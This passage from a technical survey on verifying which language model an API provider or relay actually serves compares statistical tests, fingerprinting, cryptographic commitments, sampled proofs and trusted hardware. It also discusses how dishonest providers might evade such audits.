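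| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model | Short | 29% | 53% | 83% | 98% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 76% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Short | 29% | 56% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

Models from other developers are easy to detect, while Qwen3.6-27B, the claimed model's predecessor, is the hardest. With long answers, the test usually caught this model when an outside provider served it but almost never when the developer's own platform did. Sending more requests didn't help. Both services offered the same model by name, so the difference probably comes from how they ran it. A verifier can't know in advance whether the model is being run in a way the test can catch.

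Mei and colleagues classed 26 services as honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. They based this classification mainly on the providers' own statements and a short check that the service obeyed the temperature setting, so nobody independently confirmed that the right model was running. They estimated power from simulated mixtures of substituted answers from real services and genuine answers they generated on their own copy of the model with default settings. Power could be different against a provider that combines substitution with unusual settings.

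With the same list of legitimate configurations, RUT and the MMD test both had zero power to detect 10% substitution from 200 short answers, because their limits had to be wide enough to accept every configuration on the list. Mei and colleagues adapted both methods for this comparison and gave the MMD test only two provider answers per prompt. A version closer to the original, with ten answers per prompt, also had zero power against two substitutes for Qwen at shares of up to 25%.

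API-TAIL needs the claimed model's weights and two to eight minutes on a GPU for an audit of 200 requests. The provider charged less than $0.16 for those requests.

### Checking closed models

Without the weights, a verifier can't calculate ranks or surprisals. The MMD test still works, because it needs only sample answers from a trusted source, such as the developer's official service. Testing without the weights matters most for relays, companies that resell access to several developers' models through one account. Many of those models are closed, and a relay can send a request for an expensive model to a cheap one.

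*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the relay's answers to factual questions with the official service's. Asking for the capital of France can't identify a model, because every capable model answers correctly. If a question is too obscure, even the genuine model gives a different guess each time. The test therefore uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, for which it keeps giving the same answer while other models often give another. A suitable question might ask for the year in which a minor bridge opened. The answer can be wrong, because the test checks only whether the relay's answer matches the official service's.

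When the researchers repeated such questions for four models, each model matched its own earlier answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched them 44% to 79%. Other models matched up to 96% of the answers about common facts, and even the original model repeated its answers about very obscure facts less than half the time.

To build a test, the verifier asks the official service to suggest obscure numerical facts, repeats the questions under slightly different settings, and keeps those with stable answers. It then asks the official service again and counts how often the answers differ from the stored ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic, 1.3% of 224 answers differed, or about three. Because so few mismatches give only a rough estimate of the true rate, the test uses a cautious upper estimate of 4.4%. The relay fails if, at that rate, there would be less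 than a 5% chance of seeing at least as many mismatches as it produced. If it gives valid answers to all 224 questions, it fails with 16 or more mismatches, or about 7%.

In tests on 16 services, KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement model was cheaper or in the same price class, including 12 within one model family. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of the genuine models or in 28 later ones. With only 44 checks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%.

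One audit cost $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive model in the original test, and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive in the enlarged test. Finding the questions costs extra, but the verifier can reuse them until the model changes. Fang and colleagues paid $7.07 to find 3,696 questions for six expensive models.

A modified version of KBF detects partial substitution. It sends the questions in groups of up to ten, repeats the whole set, and compares both rounds with a fresh set of answers from the official service. In simulations based on stored answers, it detected 95% of cases once a cheap substitute handled 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. A substitute in the same class as the claimed model had to handle 22% to 55% of requests to be detected at that rate. A relay that substitutes on 10% of requests would often pass.

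*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a cheaper test, in which the verifier asks a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models are poor at choosing randomly, and each has its own favourites. The verifier sends five such questions to the relay 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official service.

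For each question, a chi-squared test compares the two services' counts. Suppose the official service chose red 600 times, blue 300 times and green 100 times, while the relay chose them 20, 20 and 10 times. If both followed one distribution, the relay's expected counts would be about 29.5, 15.2 and 5.2. For each of the six counts, the test squares the difference between the actual and expected count, then divides by the expected count. The results add up to 9.3, which gives a p-value of 0.009.

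The Cauchy combination then merges the five p-values in a way that gives very small ones the most weight:

T = average of tan[π(0.5 − pⱼ)]

If the other four questions each have a p-value of 0.5, they add zero, and the combined p-value is about 0.047, just low enough to flag the relay. A plain average of the five p-values would be about 0.4, too high to flag it.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models. For the four claimed models they examined most closely, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct with 250 requests. This average includes 15 substitutes for every honest case, so a 5% false-alarm rate would lower it by only about 0.3 percentage points. An audit of one of these models cost $0.003 to $0.048, and collecting the stored answers cost $0.06 to $0.96.

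The test's results for partial substitution, like KBF's, come from simulations. When half the requests went to a substitute, the typical error in the estimated share was about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and 3 with 1,000. The simulations drew from the same stored answers that the estimate relied on, and the real substitute was always among the candidates. Estimates would probably be less accurate for live services that change over time.

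### What counts as honest

The five tests accept different things as honest, which explains many of their disagreements.

| Test | What the verifier needs | Provider answers in the main tests | What passes as honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test | Answers from a trusted copy or the official service | 250 | The same distribution of text under the same prompt and settings |
| RUT | The weights | 100 | The same distribution of scores under the same settings |
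| API-TAIL | The weights | 200 | Any listed combination of temperature, penalties, default prompt and numerical precision |
| KBF | Access to the official service | Answers to 105–681 questions | About as many changed answers as the official service gives |
| Relay test | Access to the official service | 250 | The same choices, equally often, under the same settings |

API-TAIL's list of legitimate configurations includes compressed weights, so a provider can quantize the model and still count as honest. Services that openly used 4-bit weights nearly always passed when the answers were short. When the answers were long, the test flagged some of the 4-bit services running Gemma in more than a third of audits. A buyer who cares about quantization would have to remove compressed weights from the list and measure the test's power again.

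Leaving a legitimate setting off the list can be just as misleading. The developer's own Qwen service appears to apply a penalty against repetition. API-TAIL flagged this service in 27% of short-answer audits when the list omitted penalties, and in at most 3.5% when it included them. Another service openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Whether those were false alarms depends on what the service promised its customers.

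The relay test is much stricter. Miao and colleagues kept the claimed model but changed the settings, repeating the audit 100 times for each change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. DeepSeek's model failed at least 99% of the time after moderate ones, such as an instruction to answer in lowercase. A relay that adds even a harmless instruction may therefore fail, and the buyer can't tell from the result whether the model or the instruction caused the failure.

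KBF tolerates such changes better, because a different tone or temperature rarely alters a fact the model reliably recalls. Fang and colleagues tested five models with six combinations of system prompt, temperature and added reference text. KBF raised no false alarms in 30 honest trials and detected all 60 substitutions. The MMD test also detected all 60 but flagged 29 of the 30 honest trials. Most of those flags were probably correct under the test's own null hypothesis, since the distribution of the text had changed. But the test is a poor choice for a buyer who only wants to know which model is running.

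### Surveys of real services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the MMD test to 31 services from nine providers, all offering Meta's Llama models. They counted both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions as the claimed model and flagged a service only if its output differed from both. Eleven failed, including all four from Perplexity and three of the four from Amazon. Each audit cost at most $1.

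Perplexity's answers varied less than those from Meta's weights. Either different sampling settings or a different model could explain this. The outputs of its Llama-3 8B differed from the original's about as much as those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo do. Together AI passed every test even though it openly used quantization, so a pass doesn't prove that a service runs uncompressed weights. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and says the company didn't see the results before publication.

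Formatting can also make a provider fail a test. When Zhu and colleagues checked Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test flagged it every time, while RUT flagged it in only 19% of trials. The service had left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. With the space restored, the MMD test flagged it in 21% of trials. For Llama-3.2-3B, both tests flagged the providers Nebius and Novita in at least 94% of trials.

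More recent surveys have looked at relays, which are unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined three of them with the MMD test and a fingerprinting method. At one, the text sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official models' text on both mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that passing the MMD test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

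Fang and colleagues used KBF on 28 services from six relays and flagged seven, two of them close to the limit. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, chance would account for only one or two. Six of the seven flagged services claimed to offer Claude models, the most expensive in the survey. At one relay, 48% of the answers from the supposed Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the stored answers, compared with 4.3% for the official service.

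Seven relays sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and KBF flagged five of the low-priced versions but only one of the higher-priced ones.

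## How can a provider pass the check and still serve another model?

A pass means only that the requests and evidence the verifier examined looked right. Even a very accurate check can pass while ordinary customers get another model, if the provider handles the examined requests differently from the rest or produces the evidence separately from the answers. A slightly changed model may also pass without any special effort by the provider, because the check allows for the small differences that hardware causes when a provider runs the claimed model.

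### Audits that the provider can recognize

Many audits use fixed prompts, such as benchmark questions or "What model are you?". Cai and colleagues point out that a provider that recognizes these prompts can answer them with the claimed model and serve everyone else a cheaper one. The provider can also return genuine log-probabilities for the recognized prompts. Keeping the claimed model loaded takes up memory, about two GPUs for a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, but this would be a small expense for a large service.

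A provider can also recognize an audit by its repeated prompts. The MMD test sends each of 25 prompts ten times, and the relay test sends five questions 50 times each. Audits at temperature zero stand out if most customers use a higher temperature. Setting a sampling seed could also mark a request as a likely audit, unless customers routinely set one.

A more accurate check doesn't help against recognition. If the provider recognizes a share a of audits and behaves honestly on those, the condition for deterring it becomes

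q·(1 − a)·d·P > s

In the earlier example, with 1% of requests audited, the fine had to exceed 42 times the computing cost of one answer. If the provider recognizes 90% of audits, the fine has to exceed 421 times that cost. If it recognizes all of them, no fine is large enough.

The remedy is to audit ordinary requests, selected only after the provider has answered them. Token-DiFR suits this well because it uses the text itself as evidence. A customer who sends a seed with every request can store the answers and have a random sample checked later. The sample should include requests from many customers, since a provider might treat a large account more carefully than a small one.

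A provider can also withhold information that would make a failure clear. Cai and colleagues found that benchmark scores fall at high temperatures, so a provider that doesn't disclose its temperature can blame it for a low score. They also report that several major services removed or restricted logit adjustment after researchers used it to reconstruct full sets of logits.

### Evidence produced after the answer

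If a verifier asks for hidden states after the user has received the answer, the provider can compute them with a genuine copy of the claimed model, even if another model generated the answer. Liu compared an SVIP-style check of this kind with a new protocol in which the provider commits to its evidence first. All 11 substitute models passed the SVIP-style check, and the new protocol detected every one.

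In the first result, the evidence came from the claimed model, so it naturally scored like an honest provider's. The comparison is slightly unfair to SVIP, because SVIP's provider returns its vector with the answer. But a genuine copy of the claimed model can produce that vector without writing the answer.

A commitment covers the whole answer and comes before the verifier chooses which parts to inspect, so the provider cannot prepare evidence for only those parts. Similarly, in TOPLOC's trial, volunteers submitted their fingerprints before the validators picked answers to re-run.

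In Liu's protocol, the provider commits to features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. A single feature often responds to something recognizable, such as a grammatical pattern, so researchers use these networks to study what models compute. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, which has 9 billion weights, the autoencoder turns 3,584 numbers into 131,072 features, of which about 114 are nonzero on average. The provider records the 32 strongest features and their values for each token.

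The provider combines the records in a Merkle tree, a structure built from ordinary hashes. For four tokens, it hashes each token's record to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, then hashes these in pairs to get h₁₂ and h₃₄, and then hashes those two together. The result, called the root, takes 32 bytes, and changing any record would change it. Each record's hash also includes hashes of the prompt and answer, so the provider can't reuse the tree for another reply.

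The provider publishes the root with the answer. If the verifier then asks for the third token, the provider "opens" that position by sending its record with h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes the record, combines the result with the two hashes and checks that it gets the published root. For 512 tokens, an opening needs nine hashes.

To judge the record, the verifier uses a public library of 96 short prompts, each with 32 features that the claimed model is known to activate. For each feature, it divides the difference between the recorded value f and the expected value μ by the usual noise σ, and then averages the results:

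z = average of |f − μ|/σ

If a feature should be 5.0 with noise of 0.5, a recorded value of 5.4 adds 0.8 to the sum being averaged, while a missing feature adds 10. A session fails if z exceeds the highest score from a pool of honest runs.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the limit for passing was 1.509. Four substitutes from the same and other model families scored between 52 and 81, even with an added layer that converted their hidden states. The closest attempt, a smaller Qwen model trained to imitate the claimed model's hidden states, scored 4.19, and the training raised its perplexity on ordinary text by 55%. Committing added 18.5% to the time for one pass through the model with a single request and 2.1% with a batch of 32.

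In tests on three models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights, the protocol caught every substitute, but none of the substitutes was a quantized copy of the claimed model. It also raised no false alarms, but this means little because, as with TOPLOC, the limit came from the same honest runs used to check for them.

A larger problem is that the results don't show how an honest answer to a customer's own question would score. Liu calculates that no single record of 32 features can score below 44 against all 96 library prompts, and presents this as protection against invented records. But the same limit applies to an honest record, so the honest scores of 1.5 or less must come from runs on the library prompts themselves, with a separate record for each. If the verifier had to send those prompts instead of a customer's question, the provider could recognize them, because the library is public.

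Committing first also doesn't stop a provider from having a small model write the answer, then running the claimed model over it to produce genuine features. In Liu's test on one consumer GPU, this took 97% as long as honest service, but the saving could be far larger on a busy server, as in the earlier example. A verifier therefore still needs to check how the tokens were chosen.

The verifier's selection must also be unpredictable. Some protocols calculate it from the commitment itself, which saves a round of messages but lets a provider make new commitments until the selection misses the false parts of its computation. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, tested this on GPT-2, a small older model. Each new commitment took 12.5 milliseconds, and with two false parts among 25 and five parts selected, the provider needed 1.64 attempts on average. The selection should instead depend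 on a random number from the verifier, or from a public source at a time fixed in advance, and each request should allow only one commitment. A provider that refuses to respond after seeing the selection must also face a penalty, or it could refuse whenever the selection included a false part.

### Changes that fit inside the tolerance

A verifier can choose requests well, obtain genuine evidence and still miss a small change. The table compares the methods on five such changes, using results from earlier sections.

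| Change | TOPLOC, standard limits | Activation-DiFR | Token-DiFR | MMD test on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp8 KV cache | Not tested | Usually caught from 16 tokens | Usually caught from 1,000–5,000 tokens | Not tested |
| 8-bit weights | Thin margin in preliminary tests | Not in the main tests | Not in the main tests | Caught 6–100% of the time, depending on the model |
| Short prompt edit | Caught a hidden three-word instruction; slight rewording may pass | Not tested | Not tested | Flagged 29 of 30 trials with changed prompts or settings |
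| Light fine-tuning | May pass | Not tested | Not tested | Caught more than half the time on one model |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1 | Passes | Passes | Caught on matched hardware; missed on mixed hardware for one model | No separate figures |

SVIP isn't in the table because Sun tested none of these changes, though small changes would probably pass its check. TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR can't detect a temperature change on any hardware, because the hidden states for a given text are the same at every temperature.

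TOPLOC's fixed limits may also miss heavier compression. *TensorCommitments* reports that TOPLOC detected a 4-bit copy 62% of the time. That paper proposes a competing method, but its figure fits the earlier finding that TOPLOC misses quantization because of its limits rather than its fingerprint.

In Liu's calibration, including a wider range of honest runs made it easier for a substitute model to pass. The first 64 honest runs gave a limit of 1.13. Adding 48 runs with new random seeds and a second attention kernel raised it to 1.509. The limit had to rise because the old one would have failed 24 of the 112 honest runs, all of them new. But a substitute that scored 1.3 would now pass, and the strongest imitation went from 3.71 times the old limit to 2.78 times the new one. The new seeds caused most of the increase, since the two kernels' median scores differed by only 4.6%.

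When the limit is the highest score from honest runs, adding more of those runs can raise it but never lower it. Other rules have a similar problem. For example, Token-DiFR failed to detect the higher temperature once the honest pool included an A100. Collecting more tokens reduces random error, but it doesn't help distinguish a provider's change from honest hardware that shifts the average further in the same direction.

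A verifier could set a separate limit for each combination of hardware and software. The provider would then have to state what it uses, and it might name a noisier setup than its real one to get a wider limit. The verifier could test that statement with the bit-exact predictions described earlier.

Checking each layer against its own tolerance doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Lim and Yong cite a 2026 result by Zamir, who rebuilt networks to compute the same function but let small errors in individual layers steer the final output. This requires specially constructed weights, which can be detected by comparing them with the published ones. Yao and colleagues found no successful attack on ordinary models within TAO's measured limits. The risk therefore looks small in practice, though nobody has proved a general bound.

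### TensorCommitments

The remedy in *TensorCommitments* lets a verifier without a GPU inspect the computation inside the model, rather than only compare a fingerprint or a score. The provider arranges the hidden states from every block of layers in a grid and fits a polynomial with several variables to them. It then uses public parameters prepared in advance to commit to the polynomial's value at a secret point that it doesn't know. The verifier asks for selected entries and their inputs, recalculates those entries from the published weights, and accepts small differences.

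On Llama-2-13B, the method added 98.6 milliseconds, or 0.97%, to an inference of about 10 seconds. Verification took about 12 milliseconds. The method detected 90% of 4-bit copies, 92% of copies with simplified weight matrices and 99% of copies that skipped layers. TOPLOC detected 62%, 73% and 97% of these, respectively.

The verifier can inspect only some layers. It can favour those where a change is most likely to alter the output, which it estimates from patterns in the weights. If it always does this and the provider knows, the provider can change only the other layers and escape detection every time, although only 3.98% of attacks then both escape and alter the output. If the verifier picks layers at random, 19.82% of attacks escape, and 10.62% both escape and alter the output. Random selection suits this problem better because a provider that wants to save computation would prefer the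 output to stay the same.

The method doesn't detect changes that stay within the tolerance or changes in layers that the verifier never selects. The commitments also don't establish where the hidden states came from. Someone has to generate the public parameters honestly and destroy the secret used to create them, because anyone who kept it could open a commitment to false values.

### Proofs of a random sample

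Lim and Yong replace the approximate recalculation with exact proofs. Their protocol divides the computation into chunks, roughly two for each block of layers. The provider commits to the values passing between all the chunks, then proves a random selection of the chunks. It also always proves the first and last chunks, which connect the computation to the prompt and the answer.

Llama-2-70B has 163 chunks, of which 161 are open to random selection. If b of these M = 161 chunks are wrong and the verifier selects s of them, the chance of selecting at least one wrong chunk is

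1 − C(M − b, s)/C(M, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. With three chunks selected, as in the experiment, a single wrong chunk has a 1.9% chance of selection. Skipping four blocks of layers would make about eight chunks wrong, giving a 14% chance. If half the chunks were wrong, the chance would be about 87%.

The protocol is therefore much better at detecting a provider that replaces the whole model than one that replaces a small part of it. Falsifying the values at one boundary makes only two chunks wrong, and three selections would detect this 3.7% of the time. If only one chunk is wrong, the fine would have to be more than 54 times the provider's gain to deter cheating, even if the verifier audited every request.

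The 70-billion-weight experiment ran on ordinary processors with room for only eight tokens. The model's own computation took 13.5 hours, the proof another 21 minutes and verification 46 seconds. The verifier didn't need the weights. Solberg's Sable proves thousands of tokens of a smaller model in full in less than two minutes on one GPU. The hardware is too different for a direct comparison, but so far sampling has not made these proofs fast.

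On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, proving 7 of 47 chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove all 47. The provider can also prove several requests together. Proving twelve together took 182 seconds, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds separately. But the twelve requests share one random selection of chunks, so the verifier has only one chance to find a wrong chunk.

Like the full proofs above, these proofs apply to an integer version of the model. On TinyLlama, the integer version's top token matched the floating-point model's at about 85% of positions. The prototype also used test parameters that would not be secure in a real service. Both authors work for TrueOpen, which funded the research and plans to use the protocol in its network.

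### Proofs of selected requests

IMMACULATE, a 2026 framework by Guo and colleagues, audits selected requests through verifiable computation, according to Lim and Yong, whose own protocol samples chunks within a request. The two methods could be combined.

The earlier figures for full proofs roughly indicate how much computation auditing selected requests could add. If a proof takes 50 times as much computation as the answer, proving 1% of requests adds 50% to the total, and proving 0.1% adds 5%. A proof covering the whole computation would detect a local change that a sample of three chunks usually misses. The provider must still commit to its answers before it learns which requests it has to prove, and penalties must deter cheating on the rest.

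### Trusted hardware

A provider could also run the model in a trusted execution environment, where even the machine's owner can't change the code or data. *EigenAI*'s committee does this for its re-runs, and NVIDIA offers it on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. The hardware can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, about the software and model it has loaded. If the user's requests go to that protected software, the provider can't treat audits differently from other requests or produce evidence in a separate run. The weights' hash must match the published one exactly, so comparing them also detects light fine-tuning and quantization.

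Cai and colleagues measured the cost with Llama-3-8B on one H100.

| | Without protection | With protection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, one request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Time to first token, 64 requests | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second, one request | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

The 3% loss under load matters most to a provider that charges by the token. A test of one small model on one GPU doesn't show how large the loss from protection would be for a model spread over many GPUs.

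The provider has to buy suitable hardware and agree to supply attestations. Users or auditors need published hashes of the weights and open-source serving software, or they can't tell what the signed statement refers to. The attestation must also cover the connection that carries the user's requests, because otherwise a provider could show a genuine protected machine and answer from another one. Users then have to trust the manufacturer that designed the processor and controls its signing keys, instead of the provider's account of what it runs.
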